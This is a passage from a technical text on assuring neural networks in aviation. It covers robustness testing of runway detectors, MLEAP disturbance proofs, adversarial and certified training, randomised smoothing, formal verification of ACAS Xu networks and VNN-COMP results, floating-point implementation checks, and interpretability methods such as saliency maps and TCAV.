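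Theau and Ducoffe describe a zone of guaranteed robustness where a search reaches 45 degrees of roll without causing enough failures. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because the gradient search often reached this limit at distances where GeoRobust found failures. GeoRobust's own mathematical guarantee assumes that the error never jumps as the disturbance changes, but it does jump when the detector loses the runway altogether, which the researchers scored as an error of 5,000 metres.

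LARD 2.0 also tests distribution shift. Its roughly 110,000 synthetic images come from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The researchers used about half of the 260 airports for training and the rest for testing. They trained eleven detectors of the same design: one on each source, one on each combination of four sources, and one on all five.

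The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. Detectors trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, did reasonably well on each other's images. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average. A manufacturer that trained and tested in one simulator could therefore get an excellent result with a detector that would fail in another simulator, let alone with a real camera. The collection cannot be used to test performance in rain or fog, because Bougacha and colleagues included only good weather, which is all that some of the sources can produce.

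### MLEAP's disturbance tests

The MLEAP Consortium used formal methods, covered in the next part, to prove that the crater classifier's answer would stay the same under disturbances to the image. It modelled general pixel noise and two faults that can affect a spacecraft's camera: bright streaks from radiation and halos from stray light.

| Disturbance | Largest change, in brightness levels | Images with a proof of stability |
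|---|---|---|
| Noise on every pixel | 1 | 92% |
| Noise on every pixel | 2 | 12% |
| Radiation streak | 15 | 99.8% |
| Radiation streak | 255 | 50% |
| Halo | 1 | 84% |
| Halo | 10 | 33% |

These methods overestimate how far the output can move, so an image without a proof may still be stable. The figures for pixel noise come from the more precise of two methods. The cruder one proved only 5% of images stable at two levels, so some of the drop from 92% to 12% is probably due to the method rather than the network, though the consortium could not tell how much.

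The streak results are more useful in practice. For half the images, the consortium proved that a streak of any brightness in the modelled position would not change the answer. This was possible because a streak affects few pixels. At full brightness, the proofs succeeded for 68% of the images in one class but only 25% in the other, a weakness that an average would hide.

For the much larger aircraft-damage detector, which has over 21 million weights, each proof took about half an hour, and the proofs gave no useful results for changes larger than about one level. The consortium therefore tested more severe disturbances by applying blur, noise and extra brightness to 522 images. Performance fell sharply under all of them, although it fell somewhat less for one class of dent than for the other.

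Such tests can be too severe. The simulated motion blur increased in steps of ten pixels, up to 90 pixels, while a typical dent was only 40 to 50 pixels across. Missing a dent that has been blurred over about twice its width is not a serious failure. The consortium recommends that, wherever performance becomes inadequate, an expert check whether the disturbed images are still realistic.

Its speech tests show why performance on unaltered input matters too. Two recognisers coped fairly well with recordings shortened by up to 25% to imitate fast talkers, but got worse beyond that. When the consortium gave one of them public recordings of speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, it got about 90% of the words wrong at normal speed, against a target of 10%. The unfamiliar recordings, an example of distribution shift, caused more errors than any reasonable change of speed.

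### Training a network to tolerate disturbances

**Data augmentation** is the simplest remedy. Developers add disturbed copies of the training images, such as foggier or rotated ones, and adjust the marked answers where necessary. If they rotate a runway image, they must rotate the corners too. Slides from ANITI (2024) describe a version that penalises errors on the original and on the disturbed copy together:

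total loss = loss on the original + loss on the disturbed copy

Developers can use the original input's true answer as the target for the disturbed copy, or set an acceptable range and penalise only predictions outside it. According to the slides, the trained model may be stable but inaccurate. Augmentation takes little computing time, but it gives no guarantee, even for the kinds of disturbance in the training data.

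Because an aircraft can fly beyond the ODD, Bougacha and colleagues trained two runway detectors in LARD 2.0, one only on runways within the ODD's limits and the other also on runways slightly outside them. The first found 57% of the 8,178 test runways just outside the limits, and the second found 95%.

Both detectors had an average precision of about 0.97 when the researchers gave credit for runways found just outside the limits. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed runways and false detections. When the researchers scored only runways inside the limits and counted every runway found just outside them as a false detection, the second detector scored 0.87 and the first 0.97. The more important question is whether the aircraft's other systems should use a runway position from just outside the approved conditions.

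**Adversarial training** replaces chosen disturbances with a search for the worst one. For each training image, the program looks for the change δ of at most size ε that causes the largest loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss:

choose weights to minimise the average of [largest loss over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

If the search takes ten steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. The four days of initial training for MLEAP's damage detector would become more than six weeks. The network also tends to lose some accuracy on undisturbed images, because it has to ignore faint details that a small disturbance could alter, including some that were useful.

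A network trained on adversarial examples is usually much harder to fool, but the search for those examples may have missed the worst disturbance. *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) states that defences against adversarial attacks in general do not guarantee robustness. A network trained against pixel noise may also perform no better in fog.

**Certified training** uses an upper limit on the loss in place of a search. In its simplest form, the program carries a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For example, the neuron described earlier has weights 0.5 and −1, a bias of 0.2, and inputs 1 and 0.3. If each input can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the output must be between 0.25 and 0.55. The program passes this range to the next layer, and so on to the network's output. Training then reduces the worst loss that the final range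 allows.

After training, engineers can calculate the output range for any image. If the whole range is acceptable, they have a proof for that image and that ε. The calculation takes only a few times as long as an ordinary prediction, but the ranges are often too wide because, for example, the method treats two neurons that depend on the same pixel as if they could vary separately. These errors build up from layer to layer, and training compensates by favouring simpler networks, which are often noticeably less accurate. The proof also covers only changes up to ε, so it has the same gaps for rain and movement as any other small-distance proof.

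**Randomised smoothing** works with networks too large for such calculations. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p (where p is more than a half), that answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

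R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a normal distribution. It is about 1 for p = 84% and about 2 for p = 97.7%.

The system can only estimate p from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, so R is 3.8σ. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is heavy noise of about 64 levels, and it gives R = 0.95. The guarantee would then cover one pixel changing almost from black to white. It would not cover a barely visible change in the light that shifts every pixel of a 640 by 480 image by one level, because that is a Euclidean distance of √307,200 / 255, or about 2.2, which is more than twice R.

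For corner positions, the system can take the median of the outputs instead of the most common answer. If the input is then disturbed by σ, the true median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original outputs. If those percentiles are six pixels apart, engineers cannot guarantee two-pixel accuracy.

The network also has to work on very grainy images, which usually makes it less accurate, especially for small details like distant runway corners. At 1,000 images per second, checking 100,000 copies of one image takes 100 seconds, so engineers would have to calculate the guarantees on the ground. Even 100 copies per frame would multiply the computing load in flight by 100. A confidence of 99.9% for each image also allows far more wrong guarantees than a target of 10⁻⁹ would.

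### Whether adversarial examples matter in aviation

Attackers rarely control what an aircraft's camera sees. Someone who could alter the image data inside the aircraft could probably tamper with the warning directly. A pattern painted beside a runway would have to fool the detector as the distance, angle and light changed, and airport staff would probably notice it. These are good reasons not to treat tiny pixel changes as a leading cause of accidents for a landing camera.

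The objection is weaker for systems that take their input from open channels. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can speak on an air traffic control frequency, so an attacker could send altered speech to a recogniser without going near the aircraft. The first issue of the draft joint standard does not cover such threats.

Adversarial examples are also useful when there is no attacker. If a detector fails in one combination of conditions out of a million, random testing needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of finding that failure. A search that moves towards larger errors may need only hundreds. The weaknesses it finds can lead engineers to faults in the data. In one MLEAP test of a network that classifies heartbeats, several of the recordings whose classification changed easily turned out to be mislabelled.

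Standard attack methods do not always find the inputs that make a detector fail. They were developed for pixel noise, and Theau and Ducoffe found that a gradient search could be worse than random sampling when the disturbance was a roll of the camera. An applicant who reported only that such an attack had failed would make the detector look safer than it is. For a landing system, a global search over roll, contrast, haze and dirt is more relevant, and it is practical as long as a few numbers can describe the disturbance.

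Like adaptive stress testing, this method finds failures without giving their probability. If the detector loses the runway at 12 degrees of roll and 1.3 times normal contrast, flight records can show how often that roll occurs on approach. It is harder to estimate how often that contrast occurs, because airlines have had little reason to record it.

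## Formal verification: what can be proved about a network

Formal verification can establish whether a network fails on any input in a stated set, whereas a search that finds no failure may have missed one. Engineers supply a network f, a set X of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that f(x) has the property for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. The verifier may run out of time before it does either.

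A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. It does not cover inputs outside the set X, and it cannot show that the engineers chose the right property.

### A worked example with two neurons

Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1. A person can see that this holds because y is the absolute value of x, but a verifier has to derive it from bounds.

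The simplest method is the interval calculation used in certified training. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The calculation bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x, so it allows y to reach 2 even though x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Splitting the problem by the sign of x solves it:

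- If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = −x, which is at most 1.

Every x falls into one of these cases, so the requirement holds. Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole set and, if they are too loose, splits the problem by the sign of one neuron's sum or by the range of one input. It then repeats this on each part and drops the parts that pass.

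Each ReLU has two cases, so n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In practice many combinations are impossible, and many neurons need no split. If x ranged only from 0.2 to 1, the interval calculation would show at once that the second neuron always outputs 0. Small input sets are therefore much easier to verify than large ones.

Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. For a sum z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

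y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, which proves the requirement without a split. Straight lines are not always enough. For example, a network that subtracts two identical neurons, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), always outputs 0. The upper line for the first neuron is again (x + 1)/2, and the lower line for the second can be ax, with any slope a from 0 to 1. Even the best slope, ½, gives an upper bound of ½, so the verifier has to split. The best current verifiers adjust such slopes automatically and split when that fails.

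### Reluplex and the first ACAS Xu proofs

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks that replaced a table too large for avionics memory in an early prototype of ACAS Xu. The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 neurons.

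Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, the sum before the ReLU and the value after it. The algorithm allows these variables to violate the ReLU relation temporarily and corrects one pair at a time. If a pair has needed five corrections, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, according to the sign of that neuron's sum. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons often determined the signs for all the others.

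The researchers tested ten properties, and the table shows six of them. "No turn" stands for the advisory "clear of conflict". In these networks, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "no turn" stays below a set limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
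| In similar conditions, "no turn" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| The advisory is never "no turn" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| The advisory is a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| The advisory is never a strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 network | Timed out |
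| After a weak left turn, the advisory is "no turn" or another weak left if vertical separation is large | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

The first property took about 37,000 splits per proof, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

The two kinds of counterexample had different causes. In the last row, the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. In the second row, the requirement was badly chosen. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may favour another turn even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

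Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points, and proof time depended heavily on the size of the input set. At one of these points, proving that the advisory stayed the same took 6 seconds for disturbances up to 0.01 and 4 hours for disturbances up to 0.1.

They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it only takes one run of the network. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem with conditions such as "A or B or not C", which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a condition on three values:

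1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each condition, the network outputs 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 otherwise. For "not C", it uses 1 − C. The outputs for all n conditions add up to n only if every condition holds. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that does this in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are often much easier to verify.

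### What current verifiers can do

An annual competition measures progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost.

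The ten ACAS Xu properties make up 186 problems. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, including those that Reluplex could not finish, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that calculates bounds but never splits completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

Results on other problems vary widely. The table gives the score of the best-placed tool on each set.

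| Network | Question | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators of an aircraft component's remaining life, from Collins Aerospace | Do estimates respond acceptably to changes in sensor readings? | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and biases | Does the class stay the same when pixels change slightly? | 18 of 18 |
| A simplified YOLO object detector for 52 by 52 pixel images | Does at least one box still identify the object? | 66 of 72 |
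| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | Does the class stay the same? | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Does the class stay the same? | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers that store most numbers as 1 or −1 | Does the class stay the same? | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

Levy and Perl wrote that formal methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 result shows this is no longer true for every property. However, some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons' signs fixed. Network size is a poor guide to the difficulty of verification unless the size of the input set is also known.

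The scores also do not show how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary product, because the proposers choose the problems. Several proposers removed problems that simple methods could already solve. The property checked in the YOLO problem is weaker than what a landing system needs, since the network can identify a runway with a box whose corners are in the wrong place.

Networks trained to make proofs easier have a different drawback. One classifier in the competition had to tolerate changes of eight brightness levels in every pixel. It classified about 57% of undisturbed images correctly, but the verifier could prove that it stayed correct with those changes for only 35%.

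Calculating how often a property fails is harder than finding one failure. Levy and Perl report that an exact method for calculating this frequency timed out after 24 hours on networks slightly larger than those of ACAS Xu.

Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. In a competition between 13 tools, the organisers penalised eight for at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received one penalty, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples.

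Even this count may be too low, because the organisers penalise a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On 200 problems with vision transformers, a type of image network, one tool reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers of these problems had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The tool that reported 200 proofs received ten penalties on other problems.

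An applicant who wants certification credit for a proof therefore needs a reason to trust the verifier. The verifier could write out its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. The organisers want to require this eventually. It would also help with tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second without a penalty, but a regulator would still want to know why its answers are right.

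### From one advisory to a whole encounter

The ACAS Xu properties above are open-loop, meaning they concern a single calculation by the network, but whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of calculations. For example, a network that always orders a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead could still order a left turn one second and a right turn the next, so that the aircraft barely changes course. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that, despite the earlier work, no one had yet proved that the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

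Closed-loop verification includes the movement of the aircraft. A common method is reachability analysis, in which engineers start with a set of situations, find every advisory the network could give in them, calculate where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeat. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used this kind of analysis to verify the safety of two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. But as Christensen and colleagues note, the public version of HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

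Bak and Tran allowed a much wider range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second for each aircraft, when they examined the ACAS Xu prototype. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one.

They then worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation. For each dangerous state, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept the positions from which the network would have commanded the turn that led there. The system was unsafe if a chain of these positions reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, and safe otherwise.

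Bak and Tran assumed that the system had perfect sensors, that its aircraft turned exactly as ordered and without delay, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system, but the two researchers still found collisions, including in the original system without rounding. When they restricted the speed of the aircraft carrying the system, they could prove the rounded version safe.

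The collisions are strong evidence against the prototype, because a system that fails in ideal conditions cannot be relied on in worse ones. The proof is weaker evidence of safety, since real pilots react late and real intruders turn. It also applies only to systems that round their inputs the same way. Bak and Tran checked for collisions once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. They say the method could be extended to continuous time.

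Their method only needs to run the network, so it works for networks of any size or design. But it depends on having few inputs, and nobody could run a network on every possible camera image. Other approaches have different limits. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that none was both scalable and complete, meaning able to settle any question given enough time.

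### What to prove about a camera image

For ACAS Xu, the original table serves as a specification. Engineers can check that a network agrees with the table at every grid point, or they can prove that it agrees over the continuous regions between the points, a distinction Christensen and colleagues make.

For a runway detector, engineers can write only half of such a specification, the correct output. A runway is a rectangle with known coordinates, so geometry gives its corners in the image once the camera's position and direction are known. But no formula defines the input set, because nobody can list every pixel pattern that shows a runway. Engineers therefore usually limit their proofs to images within a small distance of real ones.

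Better tools for writing requirements solve only part of the problem. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes NASA's FRET, which turns requirements in restricted English into formal logic and can check whether any design could meet them all. FRET could not yet express probabilistic requirements such as "within two pixels in 99.9% of images".

Another NASA tool, Prophecy, works in the opposite direction. It examines a trained network, generates a candidate rule of the form "if this condition holds, the output has this property", and then tries to prove it. A proved rule describes what the network does, which may differ from what it should do. If a detector depended on approach lights, a proved rule might include that dependence. An engineer reviewing the rule might notice the problem, but the proof alone would not identify it as one.

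Some requirements compare two outputs, so they don't need a definition of the right answer. Engineers might require an estimate of remaining life to fall as wear increases, which is a monotonicity property. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve several runs of a network. In a new set of 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu, four tools found a counterexample every time. Such comparisons are harder to use with images because engineers still have to define how the second image differs from the first.

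Generative camera models replace pixels with a few numbers as the inputs to be verified. One set of competition problems concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The problem designers placed an image generator in front of the steering network and treated the two as a single network with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can cover whole ranges of these inputs. Several tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

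These proofs cover changes that a person would recognise, such as a movement to the left, instead of tiny changes to pixels. But they apply only to images that the generator can produce. Two numbers cannot represent every combination of rain, shadow and worn paint, and a generator trained on images of dry taxiways may never produce an image of a wet one. The proofs also establish only that the steering output stays close to a simpler approximation, not that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

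A similar problem combines a generator that draws a vehicle at a given distance with a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems, and 12 of the answers were counterexamples. When the two networks disagree, verification does not show whether the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the other network misjudged it.

**Geometric camera models** calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The MetaRoom problems use detailed three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes, and the best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. But the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. At the example landing camera's 16 pixels per degree, that rotation would shift the image by 0.004 pixels.

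The forward movement looks a little better when scaled in proportion to distance. If an indoor object is three metres away, the equivalent movement at 1.2 kilometres from a runway is about four millimetres. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers that in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

The ranges are this small partly because the problems represent camera movement only by the lowest and highest brightness each pixel reaches. The verifier must then allow every pixel to vary independently, and most of the resulting images are views the camera could never capture. A verifier that took the camera's position as its input could avoid this, but it would have to handle the geometry as well as the network.

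Both kinds of model make the proof conditional, since the network is proved safe only if the model produces every image that the real camera could. Engineers have to test this assumption with real images, which brings back the statistical problems of incomplete data and rare conditions. A conditional proof is still useful because, if a detector fails in service on an image that the model covers, engineers know to look for a fault in the proof or the installed code.

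### From the trained model to the code that flies

Verifiers usually assume that a network computes with exact arithmetic, but an aircraft computer rounds the result of almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Compilers and processors can change the order or carry extra digits for some steps, so the same network may give slightly different answers on two machines.

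Verifiers are also subject to rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues limited the accumulated error but did not guarantee that the answers were correct. The competition's earlier rules allowed small tolerances, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can refute a proof only if it violates the property exactly, with no tolerance, when run in a fixed reference program. A tool whose counterexample misses by at most 0.0001 still earns the points, but its counterexample does not refute the proof.

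Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to show that the installed network still meets the requirements that the trained one met. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail in the description of a network:

- the mathematical formula
- the number format, including what happens when a number is too large for it
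- the order of every operation and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials
- the assignment of operations to particular hardware, with the rounding that results

If two versions match at the last level, they give identical answers down to the last bit. This is expensive to achieve, so the researchers use an error budget instead. If the trained model f₁ has an average error of E₁ and the installed model f₂ never differs from it by more than ε, then

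average error of f₂ ≤ E₁ + ε

The researchers applied this method to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017 for differences between the trained and installed versions. Other performance measures allowed smaller differences, the strictest only 0.008. They then compared the two versions on 4,288 samples.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
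|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded computer | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | no |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | no |

Changing computers made almost no difference, but reducing the number of digits had a large effect. A second network, which calculates the loads on a helicopter, also passed with 32-bit arithmetic on the embedded computer.

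A formal proof can still hold after the conversion if it has enough margin. Suppose a verifier proves that the best advisory's score exceeds every other score by at least 0.01 throughout a set of inputs. If the installed code changes each score by at most 0.004, the gap shrinks by at most 0.008, so the advisory stays the same. But the limit of 0.004 has to hold for every input in the set, and Valot and colleagues measured differences only on samples. They acknowledge this and suggest proving the limit in future work. They also question an EASA objective, IMP-08, that confines this check to the test set.

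The software tools caused further difficulties. The researchers exported their models to ONNX, a widely used file format for networks. ONNX's definitions of some operations lack important details, and it does not specify what happens when a number exceeds its format's range. A working group has begun a stricter version for safety-related uses. None of the ONNX code generators the researchers considered supported the weight estimator's main operation, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software.

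## Interpretability for engineers and certifiers

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its outputs. A proof that the outputs have some property does not explain this. For example, engineers could prove that a runway detector stays accurate to within two pixels on a set of images and still not know whether it relies on the painted edge lines or the approach lights.

### Interpretability, explainability and their audiences

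Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Interpretability is best treated as a property of the model, meaning the degree to which people can understand how its internal workings produce its outputs. Explainability is a property of the whole system, and EASA defines it as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

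A system can be interpretable without giving its user information, and vice versa. The two-neuron network that computes an absolute value is interpretable, since anyone can work out what it does from its weights, but it gives its user no information. A landing system could use a simple calculation of the sun's angle to warn that the sun is low and the corner positions are unreliable, even if nobody understands its network.

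EASA divides explainability by audience. Developers, certification staff, maintenance engineers and accident investigators need a detailed view of the model's inner workings so they can find errors, bias and conditions in which it performs badly. Pilots and controllers need information that suits the operation and the time available.

An explanation can also cover either a single output or the whole model. "In this image, the left corner's position depended mostly on the edge line" explains one output and doesn't cover the next image, where the approach lights may matter more. "The network locates corners by finding where two painted lines meet" explains the whole model and is much harder to establish, because one exception makes it false.

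Under objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03, applicants list the people other than end users who need explanations, state what each group needs, and document the methods that will meet those needs. EASA gives examples of methods, including saliency maps, but calls them illustrative. EXP-03 does not specify how to test whether a method's explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what the network does. This gap is serious because some popular methods have failed such tests.

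### Three uses in certification, and the evidence each needs

The most ambitious use of interpretability is to replace the traceability between requirements and code that engineers lose with a trained network. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a complex network's inner design transparent enough. If engineers claim that 40 neurons locate the left edge of the runway, they can test this by intervening on those neurons, for example by fixing them at their average values. The network's estimates of the two left corners should then move a long way, while its estimates of the right corners stay within two pixels of where they were. If the right corners move further than that, the claim is wrong or incomplete.

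Passing this check would not be enough to restore traceability, which also involves finding parts of the network that serve no requirement. An explanation of 95% of a 300-neuron network leaves 15 neurons unexplained, and an unwanted function could depend on them. Evidence for traceability therefore has to cover the whole network, including how its parts interact.

Interpretability could also reveal unintended behaviour, such as a dependence on approach lights. This use is less demanding because the explanation only has to suggest something to test. Engineers can then remove the lights from a few hundred images and measure how far the predicted corners move, which takes about an afternoon, so a wrong explanation wastes little time.

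The best evidence that a method can expose this kind of flaw would be a blind trial with planted faults. Researchers could train 20 detectors, make ten of them depend on the lights, and ask engineers who do not know about the lights to identify the faulty ones from explanations alone. Someone guessing would have only a 2% chance of classifying 15 or more correctly. The sound detectors matter as much as the faulty ones because a method that flags every network as faulty is useless.

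The third use is investigating failures. A frozen network gives the same answer to the same image, so investigators can replay the image, change one thing at a time and see what corrects the error. If removing a reflection from wet asphalt corrects the predicted corners, and similar reflections cause similar errors in other images, that is good evidence that the reflection caused the error.

Replay requires a record of the network's inputs. Under EXP-09, EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, stored in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne. A 640 by 480 greyscale camera taking ten images a second produces about 11 gigabytes an hour before compression. Ordinary photographic compression would save space but alter the pixels, so the network might give a different answer in replay than it gave in flight. An applicant would have to store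 the images without loss or show that compression does not change the network's output.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image according to how much they affect an output. The simplest version uses the gradient:

importance of a pixel = size of (change in output per unit change in that pixel)

For a runway detector, the output could be the horizontal position of the near left corner. An engineer would hope to find bright pixels along the runway's edge and worry about any on a nearby hangar.

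The gradient describes only tiny changes, which can make it misleading. Suppose a network's confidence that it has found a runway is

confidence = 1 − ReLU(1 − (lights + paint))

where each quantity is 1 if the feature is clearly visible and 0 if it is missing. With both visible, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 2 = −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the confidence is 1. Dimming the lights slightly changes nothing, and neither does fading the paint. The gradient is therefore zero for both, and the map would suggest that neither matters, although removing both would reduce the confidence to 0. Other methods try to avoid this problem. Integrated gradients, for instance, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

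In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained network. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

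The researchers tested whether each method's maps changed when they randomised the network's later layers. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which was popular for its sharp maps, failed because its maps hardly changed. It was acting much like an edge detector. On a runway image, an edge detector would clearly highlight the runway's edges whatever the network had learned, and an engineer would probably find the map reassuring.

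Later work showed that passing these checks is not enough. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) removed the pixels that each method ranked as most important, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are removed at random. On ImageNet photographs, a network retrained with 90% of the pixels removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on full images. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice, but some methods that average many noisy maps did much better. Because the test retrains the network, its results tell engineers more about where the useful information lies in the images than about how the original network uses it.

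In the test most relevant to certification, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted false clues in training images, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and checked whether explanations would reveal a network's dependence on them (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which clue to look for, especially with the blur, which has no definite place in the image. They could likewise miss a detector's reliance on the slight haze in one airport's pictures. Saliency methods also sometimes pointed to a clue that the network did not use.

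### Tests for named concepts

Instead of asking which pixels matter, engineers can ask whether a particular idea matters. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced a widely used way to do this, called TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether approach lights affect a runway detector, engineers would follow these steps:

1. Collect images with approach lights and comparable images without them.
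2. Run both sets through the network and record the outputs of one internal layer.
3. Fit a simple linear classifier that separates the two sets of recordings. This gives a direction in the layer that corresponds to "more approach lights".
4. For a set of runway images, calculate whether a small move in that direction would raise the network's confidence.

The score is the share of images for which shifting the network's internal activations in the direction associated with lights would increase its confidence. Engineers repeat the procedure with random sets of images in place of the images of lights, because even a meaningless direction gives some score. If the lights score 0.9 and random sets score around 0.5, the network's confidence probably depends on the lights or on something that accompanies them. Large airports tend to have both lights and wide runways, so the comparison images need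 to include wide runways without lights.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a problem where they could determine the right answer. They printed captions such as "cab" on photographs and trained several networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions from the test images and measured each network's accuracy, which showed whether it had been using the picture or the caption. TCAV's scores closely matched these results.

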